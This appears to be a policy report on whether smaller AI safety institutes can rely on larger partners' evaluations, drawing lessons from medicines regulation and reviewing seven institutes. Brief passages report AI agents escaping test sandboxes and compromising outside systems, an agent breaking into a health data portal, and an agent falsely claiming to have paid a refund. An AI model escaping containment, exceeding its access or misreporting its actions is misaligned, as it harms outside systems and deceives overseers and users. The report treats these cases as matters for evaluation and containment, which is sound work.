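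Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows evaluators to vary the prompts and settings to get each model's best performance, as long as they keep the same graders. Using the same graders makes scores comparable, but a mistake in a grader then affects every model's score. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saving the models' answers and grading a sample again with a different program or with people. They don't have to run the models again, so even a small institute could afford it.

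Repeating the whole test with the same tools is less useful, because a faulty scorer can give the same wrong result every time. The Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and also to demonstrate internal and external validity. External validity means the results hold outside the test.

The Network also recommends inspecting test questions by hand where possible. Its members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for instance by analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited. These checks take staff time that a shared tool was supposed to save, but without them an institute can't tell whether its scores reflect the model or a mistake in the test.

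### Running a borrowed sandbox safely

A faulty sandbox can do more harm than a faulty scorer, because an agent that escapes may damage systems outside the test. In 2026, containment failed even in evaluations by well-staffed organisations. In an October letter, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The letter followed cases in which AI models escaped inadequate sandboxes and compromised outside systems.

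An institute that downloads a sandbox still has to decide which networks the agent can reach, which passwords are on the machine, who watches the test and who can stop it. An inexperienced team might get this wrong. In the joint cyber test, for example, an agent couldn't download a file it needed. The quickest fix would be to connect the sandbox to the internet, but that would also give the agent a way to attack other computers. Copying the file into the sandbox beforehand is safer but takes more work, especially if many tasks have the same problem.

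The scientists also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. An institute can do this with an open-weight model on its own computers. If it tests a closed model over the internet, it can isolate the machine where the agent runs commands, but it depends on the developer to contain the model itself.

When many institutes copy the same sandbox, they may all inherit its security holes. A registry of incidents would help smaller institutes hear about such holes without relying on personal contacts, though the scientists proposed making it public only eventually. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if she is right about Europe, an institute in Nairobi would still need someone to tell it that its sandbox was unsafe.

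## What does medicines regulation show about relying on another country's tests?

Small medicines regulators have long had the same problem as the smaller AI safety institutes. They can't repeat every study of every drug sold in their countries, so they use the work of larger regulators. In 1969, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a scheme for countries to vouch for the quality of medicines they export. Medicines regulators have also measured how well some of these arrangements work, which AI safety institutes have barely begun to do.

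### Reliance, recognition and work-sharing

WHO (2021) defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying authority is still accountable for the result. If Zambia approves a drug because of a European report and the drug harms patients, the Zambian regulator has to answer for the approval. WHO's (2026) list of medical device regulators likewise leaves responsibility with whoever uses the list.

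Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts another's decision without assessing the product again. This usually requires binding legal provisions. Before two countries can recognise each other's decisions, they normally have to show that their systems are equivalent, which takes considerable time. In work-sharing, several authorities assess an application together or divide it between them, and then each makes its own decision.

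A medicines regulator that relies on a partner's assessment must still check, at a minimum, that the product is the one the partner assessed, with the same ingredients, strength and manufacturing process. It may also need to check whether the findings apply at home, since a tablet that keeps well in Oslo may spoil in a humid climate, and local patients may have other diseases or take other medicines. An AI safety institute would have to check similar things about a partner's results, such as whether a model that refuses to help with fraud in English also refuses in Kiswahili.

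WHO says that "reliance does not imply dependence", but its guidance sets conditions. A regulator needs staff who can make good use of a foreign report, and it must keep its own experts for local work such as monitoring side effects. It should use reliance to build its capacity, not as a reason to cut it. A WHO survey found reliance especially common among well-resourced regulators, so it isn't only a stopgap for weak ones.

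The guidance also recommends that authorities rely on the original assessment where possible, but accepts that they may sometimes use a decision that was itself based on another authority's. A chain of such decisions could make one examination look like several, just as ten institutes using the same faulty program would appear to confirm one another's results.

This kind of checking requires more than a partner's conclusion, and WHO calls the lack of access to complete assessments a major barrier to reliance. Medicines regulators can exchange confidential reports under agreements, sometimes with the manufacturer's consent, but AI safety institutes have fewer established ways to share sensitive results.

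Reliance can be quick when the partner has already done the full assessment and shares it. In one WHO procedure, national regulators use WHO's assessments to register products. WHO reported that countries had registered 38 diagnostic products this way in an average of 71 days, against a limit of 90. This doesn't show whether the national regulators became more capable.

### Joint reviews in southern Africa

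In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess medicines together through an initiative called ZaZiBoNa. All four had large backlogs, high staff turnover and little capacity to assess complex products. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the initiative's first six years using published statistics, meeting records and internal documents.

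A company submits the same application to at least two active member countries and pays each country's fee. A coordinator assigns one country to write the first review and another to write a second. WHO checks the quality of both reviews, and assessors discuss them at a quarterly meeting. The group then makes a recommendation, and each country decides for itself whether to register the medicine.

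By October 2019 the group had considered 289 products and finished with 203. It recommended 56 per cent of these and rejected 20 per cent, and companies withdrew the other 24 per cent. The group aimed for a median of 9 months to a recommendation. The median was 5 months in 2014 and 9 months in every later year up to October 2019 except 2018, when it was 18. By December 2021 the group had assessed 333 applications, with a median of 12 months, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*.

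Sithole and colleagues say that registration through the ZaZiBoNa joint assessment initiative was faster than in most of the individual countries. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it, because they leave out the time each country spent on the application before the joint assessment and on registering the medicine afterwards. The review also didn't compare similar medicines that went through the two routes. At least one author worked for Zimbabwe's regulator, which supplies the initiative's coordinators.

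Some of the delay was more administrative than scientific. Countries sent questions to manufacturers late or not at all, and most tracked applications by hand. A shared assessment could not fix these problems, because each country still had to run its own office.

Sithole and colleagues don't report how many reviews each country led. Zimbabwe, a leading member of ZaZiBoNa, wrote both first and second reviews, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. But the initiative accounted for only 11 per cent of Zimbabwe's registrations in 2017 and 2019, and 4 per cent in 2018.

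It is also unclear whether weaker regulators took on more work over time. To become an active member of ZaZiBoNa, a country needs a law on registering medicines, suitable guidelines, and staff who can assess applications and inspect factories. Countries without these can join only as observers. The number of active members had risen from four to nine by 2019, with the addition of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malawi, Mozambique, South Africa and Tanzania. But these countries needed this capacity before they could qualify, so the increase doesn't show that ZaZiBoNa created it. All 16 countries in the region had joined by the end of 2021, but a study from around that time still counted nine active members, so probably none of the four observers of 2019 had become active members.

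The evidence that staff learned is better, though it comes from the regulators themselves. They held 16 training sessions in six years, and according to the Zimbabwean evaluation, joint reviews trained staff to assess active ingredients and biological medicines. Beginners can also learn on factory inspections, where each team normally has a lead inspector, a second inspector and an observer, all from different countries. The two senior roles rotate among countries with competent inspectors. A count of observers who later led an inspection would show whether this works, but Sithole and colleagues don't give one.

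Most of this practice was on familiar products. About 95 per cent of the 289 were generics, which are copies of existing medicines, and only four were new drugs. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines*, which covers six regulators in the region, still advised them to build the capacity to review new substances that no reference regulator had approved. A regulator cannot rely on an assessment that nobody else has made, and Kenya likewise cannot rely on British test results for the fraud that worries its ministers if Britain never tested for it.

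The AI joint tests concentrated leadership more than ZaZiBoNa's rules do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded every member's role from the published reports and found that Britain and Singapore were among the leaders of all three tests. It found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. The paper acknowledges that members may have had roles the reports didn't record, and Canada did run a small filter model in the agent test. The coding covers what each institute did but doesn't assess how well.

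### Grading the regulator

WHO used the label "stringent regulatory authority" for the medicines regulators it trusted most. To qualify, a regulator had to belong to an international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, observe it, or have a binding recognition agreement with one of its members. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made “More Transparent” In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities*, WHO is replacing this label with "WHO-listed authority", which a regulator must pass an assessment to earn.

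The assessment starts with WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool. The Gates Foundation, which supported its development, says the tool has about 300 indicators in nine areas, such as laboratory testing, clinical trials and market surveillance. WHO uses the results to place a regulator at one of four maturity levels. At level 1 some elements of a regulatory system exist, at level 3 the system is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. WHO assigns separate levels for medicines and for overseeing vaccine production, so a weakness in either one stays visible.

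To become a listed authority, a regulator must reach level 3 and then have its performance evaluated separately (Devex, *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*). WHO publishes the names of regulators at levels 3 and 4, most recently in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities* (2026). Regulators in the same regional initiative can therefore have different grades, and anyone deciding whether to rely on them can look up the difference.

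Regulators could reach a higher maturity level by learning to satisfy the indicators without doing better work, much as Mozambique's finance reforms scored better on paper than in practice. The separate performance evaluation should make this harder. Even so, the level is more informative than a count of partnerships. The medical technology industry group APACMed (2026) complains that some reliance programmes use "vanity metrics", such as the number of agreements, when they should measure time saved or stronger institutions. A count of memorandums between AI safety institutes would have the same flaw, but these institutes have no established equivalent of the maturity levels.

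### One sample, many laboratories

Laboratories have a more direct way to check their work, called proficiency testing. An organiser checks that a material, such as water containing lead, is uniform and sends each laboratory a portion. The laboratories measure it separately and report their results, and the organiser compares each result with a reference value. Chemical Proficiency Testing's *CPT Statistical Manual* (2019), from an Australian government provider, describes the statistics behind these steps. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023) sets competence requirements for organisers.

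A common score is

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / target standard deviation,

where the target standard deviation is the amount of variation the organiser considers normal. Under the usual international rules, as Eurachem explains, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one at least 3 away from zero is unacceptable, and anything in between is a warning. If a laboratory's results vary exactly as much as the target allows, about one in twenty will still fall outside the acceptable range by chance, so one warning proves little.

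The maths scores from the 2024 AI pilot show how this could work for AI safety institutes. After Singapore corrected its score, the three results were 94.8, 96.2 and 96.4 per cent. Suppose an organiser had used the middle result, 96.2 per cent, as the reference value and chosen a target standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Result | Score | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 0.1 | Acceptable |
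| Britain | 94.8% | −0.9 | Acceptable |
| Singapore, before the correction | 89.9% | −4.2 | Unacceptable |

The pilot teams noticed the discrepancy without such a score, but nobody graded them. The other members ran no tests that anyone could have graded.

In the later exercises, members mostly divided the work. Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili and France graded them in French, so nobody could tell from their results which team graded more accurately. Where teams graded the same attempts, as Japan and Australia did in English, they could find disagreements but couldn't tell who was right without a reference grade. Members could therefore finish all three exercises without learning how their work compared with an agreed standard.

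An organiser could run a scored exercise without access to secret models by sending every institute the same open-weight model, questions and settings, or the same hundred transcripts to grade. The hard part would be setting the reference value against which results are scored, because nobody can add a known amount of danger to an AI model the way a chemist can add a known amount of lead to water. The organiser could use the participants' typical result, but if most of them had the same faulty scoring program, an institute with a correct one would get a bad grade. Experts could agree on the right grades for a set of transcripts beforehand, which should work well for clear cases and less well for cases such as an agent that starts a harmful task and then stops to ask a question.

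Even a perfect score would show only that an institute can carry out a measurement someone else has defined, not that it could choose a useful question for its own government.

### Where the comparison fails

Medicines regulators agree much more closely than AI safety institutes on what they are measuring. A generic drug should deliver the same substance to the bloodstream at about the same rate as the original, and trials of new drugs measure outcomes such as survival or blood pressure. The institutes have not settled how a score on a hacking test relates to the damage a model could do.

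Medicines regulators also get far more information than AI safety institutes. A company that wants to sell a medicine submits a dossier on its quality, safety and effectiveness, and a second regulator can ask for the same dossier. An AI safety institute may see only a model's answers. It also can't easily check that it is testing the same version as its partner, because a developer can change a hosted model's settings or safeguards between the two tests.

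Companies have a strong reason to cooperate with medicines regulators because they need approval before they can sell a drug. Most AI safety institutes can't stop a developer from releasing a model, and even the EU AI Office has no general system for approving models in advance. Under WHO's definition, reliance is for an authority that has a decision to make. An institute with no such decision to make can advise a minister, but the minister may also lack the power to keep the model off the market.

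AI testers also have less time than medicines regulators. ZaZiBoNa's nine months may be a good result for a medicine that doctors will prescribe for decades. In its order of June 2026, the American government asked AI developers for only 30 days between submitting a model for testing and releasing it, so a joint review at ZaZiBoNa's pace would finish about eight months after the release.

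## What can the smaller institutes do by themselves now?

Nobody grades AI safety institutes as WHO grades medicines regulators, so the best evidence of what each one can do alone is its work outside the joint tests. In February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, the Network's members listed questions about evaluation that they hadn't settled. Three smaller institutes each published an article on one of these questions in July. Singapore's covered how to test complete AI products, Canada's covered what evaluators should publish, and France's covered what to do first when resources are short. An institute could write a good article on any of these without running a model, but the articles still give some idea of how well each institute's staff understand testing. Singapore's also describes a kind of testing that rarely needs an American developer's permission.

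### Singapore and the testing of finished products

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls a whole product, such as an online shop's complaints chatbot, an AI system. Besides the model, it may include company documents that the model can search, filters that block bad requests or answers, and tools for acting on a customer's account. A model on its own might invent a historical fact. The same weakness could lead the shop's chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent could then pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it hadn't.

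Public benchmarks don't cover the shop's refund policy, so the evaluators must write their own test. On the institute's advice, they would first list the ways the agent could fail, the harm each failure would do, and the safeguards already in place. They would then connect to the agent as customers do, with its filters on and its memory of earlier conversations intact. They would use a copy of the payment system so that no real money moves. Their requests would imitate those of ordinary customers, confused customers and fraudsters.

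Scoring has to cover both the result and how the agent reached it. If the shop has a fixed refund procedure, the evaluators can check whether the agent used its tools in the right order. That check would be unfair to an agent that is free to choose its own steps, so they would instead look at the shop's records afterwards. They would also compare what the agent did with what it told the customer.

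Such a test has no standard pass mark. The institute suggests that evaluators name some failures that are unacceptable however well the agent does otherwise, and repeat the test until the shop has fixed them. For other failures, they can compare the agent with its previous version, with similar products, or with people who do the same job. But an agent that leaks customers' data half as often as its predecessor may still leak far too much.

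This approach suits small institutes because the shop, or a local bank or hospital, controls access to its own product. A government usually has more influence over a hospital in its own country than over a developer in San Francisco. But Singapore's institute warns that evaluators need subject experts, legal knowledge, realistic test data and software to connect to each product. They also have to keep monitoring the product after launch because its behaviour can change.

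The institute adapted its advice from a handbook by IMDA, Singapore's communications and media authority, and took very little from Britain. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, had launched a practical trial in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, based in Singapore and eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). Most of the firms wrote test data for the particular product, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated users. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check products open to the public for harmful content. They graded the answers mainly with people and judge models, and many warned that judge models needed checking.

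The trial shows that Singapore can organise useful testing at home, but IMDA and the foundation ran it and private firms did the tests. This matters for judging the institute, though a minister may not care which public body found the answer. The institute's own record rests more on the joint tests it led and the study of data leaks it did with South Korea. It cites that study as an example of how to build a realistic test environment, so some of its knowledge comes from a partner that was also learning.

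A refund test won't show whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station, so Singapore's government still needs a partner's results, or tests of its own, to find that out. Singapore also wants its businesses to adopt AI, and the AI Verify Foundation began the trial partly because it believed generative AI could do society and the economy a great deal of good. A body with that aim may find it awkward to publish test results that put businesses off AI.

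### Canada and what evaluators should publish

Canada's institute does its research in two ways, according to its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It funds experts in Canada and abroad to study AI safety through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. It also runs projects that support the government's own priorities, including the joint tests and advice for developers, users and the public. The research through CIFAR would probably continue if Britain withdrew, because Canada pays for it and had strong AI researchers long before it had an institute. But researchers funded by grants aren't on call, so a minister who needed a model tested within a week would have to rely on the institute's own staff.

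In July, ISED, Canada's department for innovation, published the article on disclosure, which recommends that evaluators tell readers as much as is safe. They should explain the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, how uncertain the result is, and any ties they have to the developer. The institute says this is consistent with the American and Network guidance, but the article also covers tests that people grade.

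The advice on uncertainty gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. If a second model answers 87 correctly, its interval overlaps with the first model's, so it may not be better.

That is right for 100 questions, but evaluators shouldn't turn it into a rule that overlapping intervals mean no difference. Suppose the models answered 830 and 870 questions out of 1,000. By the same method, their intervals would be about 80.5 to 85.2 per cent and 84.8 to 88.9 per cent, which still overlap slightly. Yet the standard error of the difference between the scores is

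√(0.83 × 0.17 / 1000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is two and a half times as large, which would happen by chance only about once in 80 tests if the models were equally good. Evaluators who want to compare two models should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself.

The institute announced a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and wants to work with the industry on safety research and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Under the institute's own advice about ties to developers, any report it publishes on a Cohere model should mention the memorandum. The agreement could still be valuable if it lets the institute test a model before release without asking Washington, but it's unclear whether it does.

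Some information is too dangerous to publish, so the institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the faults. If a test contains instructions for making a weapon, evaluators should publish how they built and checked it but withhold the questions. They could pass details of successful jailbreaks to the developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members. Sharing these details would help smaller institutes that now hear only a partner's conclusions, but the proposal is Canadian and doesn't bind Britain or the United States.

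Like the Network's guidance, the article recommends keeping some harmless questions private too, so that models don't train on them. Because developers can also train on new questions generated from the published ones, the institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions. It suggests that the Network's members are well placed to hold these questions and run the tests.

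A small institute could produce a secret test well, because a few people who know a language and a country's laws can write several hundred questions and keep them safe without a supercomputer. But outsiders can't correct questions they never see. In the second joint test, evaluators found translations that had changed the meaning of a prompt, and mistakes like these could go unnoticed for years in a secret test. Two institutes could check each other's questions, though this would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

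Canada has borrowed from Britain mainly for research. The two governments agreed in 2024 to share computing, and in July 2025 the Canadian institute joined the British one in funding research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Canadian researchers worked on such questions before either agreement, so the partnership probably did more to expand their work than to start it. The institute's contribution to decisions at home is harder to establish, because the government note describes guidance and tools for policy across government as an aim.

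### France and testing on a small budget

France already had experienced AI evaluators when it launched its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. INESIA brings together four existing bodies: Inria, the metrology laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Two Inria researchers said in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* that these bodies had worked together on AI evaluation for more than a year before the launch. LNE (2025) reported that it had specialised in testing AI for over 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots.

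LNE reported these figures itself, and most of the evaluations must predate today's chatbots, so the figures don't show that LNE can test a frontier model for hacking skills. But they make it likely that the French criticism of the judge instructions in the 2025 agent test drew on long experience rather than on a partner's teaching. INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't employ people or sign contracts in its own name. Whether French testing would continue without foreign partners therefore depends on INESIA's four member bodies, which all have other work.

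The July article *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* gives the view of a smaller institute, France's INESIA. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, it advises evaluators to start from a decision, run a light test first, and state the limits of what they did. Singapore's institute similarly advises starting with a small sample, and refers readers to the French article.

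The decision has to come first, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a regulator asks whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the evaluators run a light test of 30 independent questions.

| How often the chatbot gives dangerous advice | Chance that 30 questions reveal nothing | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 4% | 29 |
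| 1 answer in 50 | 55% | 149 |
| 1 answer in 200 | 86% | 598 |

Thirty questions are enough if the regulator would act only on a chatbot that fails at least one time in ten. But if one dangerous answer in 200 would be too many, a clean result from 30 questions is almost no evidence that the chatbot is safe. Stopping there would save money but could miss the problem, which is the same danger the British institute warns about with cheap cyber tests. INESIA's method therefore works best for common failures. For rare and serious ones, evaluators should at least report what failure rate their test could have missed, as INESIA's advice on stating limits would require.

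INESIA also has an unusually clear list of what its government wants. Its plan for 2026 and 2027 contains eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026). INESIA is to supply testing tools to at least 16 national regulators that will enforce the EU AI Act. Since 2025, ANSSI has led a project that catalogues known attacks on AI products and ways to limit the damage. The project will also develop security tests for outside auditors to carry out. Other projects include shared computers and programs for evaluation, and an open-source library for checking software that detects AI-generated text, images and sound.

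One project aims to provide a check on developers' own risk assessments. LeMagIT points out that for the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, outsiders mostly have to trust what developers say. INESIA's members want to assess ways of reducing these risks and assemble test data. Another of the eleven projects is to strengthen France's place in the Network. That may help the other projects, but it treats membership as an achievement in itself.

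The minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, said the plan gave INESIA "un cap clair et ambitieux" (a clear and ambitious course). LeMagIT complained that nobody had published dates for the most important results. DigitalEurope, which represents large technology companies, argued that the structures for enforcing the AI Act were incomplete and called for a delay to the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives INESIA longer to finish some of its tools.

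The French research institute Inria also launched a €13.5 million programme in September 2026 to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme is part of France 2030, the state's investment plan. France would probably have paid for this research without the Network, though Inria's work with foreign institutes may have influenced which problems it chose.

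### South Korea's regular tests

South Korea provides the best evidence of an institute testing models to inform its own government. The government runs a competition in which Korean teams develop foundation models, so that the country depends less on foreign ones. A representative of the Korean institute has said that it evaluates each of these models for performance and safety every six months, and that very few other institutes test on a fixed cycle.

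Regular testing is good practice for an institute because its staff have to repeat their work, explain why a score has changed, and keep their tools running between rounds. The teams whose models are tested also have an obvious reason to cooperate, so the institute doesn't have to compete with American testers for access. Contamination is a bigger problem, because a team that has seen one round's questions can train on them before the next. The Korean institute would need fresh or private questions each time, as its Canadian counterpart recommends.

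The arrangement also has a conflict of interest, because the institute doing the testing belongs to a government that hopes for a successful national model and may not welcome a poor safety result. Evidence that a team had once lost support because of a safety score would be reassuring, but it's unclear whether that has ever happened.

Larger partners probably contributed little to these tests. The Korean government would have wanted someone to compare the models anyway, and it could draw on ETRI, the laboratory that houses the institute. Practice with Singapore may have contributed more to the institute's skill in testing agents.

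### Japan's guides, tools and contractors

Japan's institute has concentrated on helping companies. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, the institute's work on guides and on its own evaluation tool would continue, and AnswerCarefully, the Japanese dataset from the second joint test, would still exist.

Testing the most advanced models is a newer task for Japan's institute. Together with the Cabinet Office, it has hired a Tokyo company to build an environment for evaluating frontier models and to work out how to test models like Mythos safely, according to an engineer at the company. A domestic contractor is easier to keep than a secondee from London, and the contract suggests that the Japanese government has a question of its own that it wants answered. But an institute with about 30 staff, some of them part-time, still needs people who can judge the contractor's work, or it will depend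 on a supplier instead of a foreign partner.

The same engineer sharply criticises Japan's approach. Singapore has specialised in checking AI products and South Korea tests its national models, but the engineer thinks Japan hasn't chosen a speciality. The engineer also thinks that Japanese officials' research plans and lists of risks are too rigid, and that the institute's staff too rarely join public debates with their foreign counterparts. Talented researchers therefore have little idea what they would work on if they moved to Tokyo.

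The engineer knows the work from inside but also campaigns for a pause in AI development, so probably wants the institute to give advanced models more attention than the government does. There is a good case for the institute's choice, because many more Japanese companies will use AI than build it, and most of them need a test they can run next month. The criticism about recruitment is harder to answer, because the institute can't check a contractor's frontier tests without some of the people it is failing to attract.

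### What Australia and Kenya have

Australia's institute is very new. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was still establishing it in May 2026, though by July it had contributed to the Network's guidance. Its current staff numbers and full mandate are unclear. Its agreements with Canada and Britain mention joint research and shared information, which gives some idea of its planned work but not of what its staff can do.

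Australia used outside researchers to test agents before it had an institute, so it should have less trouble than most countries staffing one. It also has at least one urgent question of its own, because an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June. It is not known whether anyone at the institute worked on that case.

Kenya's position is less certain because it joined the Network without clearly saying whether it would establish an institute. In a July 2026 blog post, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that the Network brings together "Institutes globally" and included Kenya in its list. The Network itself simply listed Kenya as a member country (NAAIMES, 2026). The blog post's general phrase is weak evidence that Kenya has a separate institute, and it gives no information about such an institute's staff or mandate. If the institute exists, its start date is also unclear.

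Kenya has people who can grade Kiswahili answers, write fraud tasks and build the simulated tools those tasks use. It is unclear who employs them. They may work for the government, or for a university or company that it asked for help. If the Network had required the minimum level of expertise that CSIS proposed, Kenya and Australia might not have qualified in 2024, and the agent test might not have included the Kenyan fraud tasks.

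A Kenyan team could realistically try Singapore's approach next. A phone company that offers mobile-money customers an AI assistant could let evaluators test the assistant with simulated accounts. The team already has fraud tasks to adapt, Inspect is free, and nobody would have to share an unreleased model. The government would need enough authority to persuade the phone company to cooperate, and a ministry or regulator ready to act if the assistant helped a thief.

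### How the seven do on the four checks

The table applies the four checks to each country's institute, or to its team where the institute is new or may not exist. "Met" means that published work or public statements give good evidence of the ability. "Partly met" means that the evidence covers only some of the work, or that a partner or people outside the institute may have supplied an essential part. "Unknown" means that there is too little evidence either way.

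All seven countries get "partly met" for finding a partner's mistakes. In the joint tests, teams from every country questioned scores or grades, and several explained what had gone wrong. But the organisers had asked the teams to compare their grades with the judge's, so this is weaker evidence than if they had repeated a partner's finished test unprompted.

No institute is rated "met" for answering its own government's question. That rating requires a decision that used the institute's answer, and we found none, although such decisions may exist in confidential papers. South Korea comes closest, and France has the clearest list of requests.

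The absence of "not met" marks isn't reassuring either. Giving that mark would require evidence that an institute had tried something and failed, and institutes have little reason to publish their failures.

| Country | Would the work continue if the partner withdrew? | Can it alter the tool or the test? | Can it find a mistake in the partner's result? | Can it answer its own government's question? |
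|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Met: own toolkit and staff who ran a full joint test | Met: built and changed its own tests | Partly met | Partly met: advice on testing products |
| South Korea | Met: own test system and regular tests at home | Met: varied one test and built another | Partly met | Partly met: tests national models; effect on decisions unclear |
| France | Partly met: long experience at LNE, little evidence on frontier models | Met: rewrote judge instructions and ran the test again | Partly met | Partly met: clear requests, most results still to come |
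| Japan | Partly met: own guides and tool; frontier testing still in preparation | Met: built its own evaluation tool | Partly met | Partly met: tools for companies; frontier work under contract |
| Canada | Partly met: research funded at home; little evidence of tests run alone | Partly met: added a small filter experiment | Partly met | Unknown |
| Australia | Unknown | Partly met: varied the cyber tests, with outside researchers | Partly met | Unknown |
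| Kenya | Unknown | Partly met: wrote tasks and tools that Singapore ran | Partly met | Unknown |
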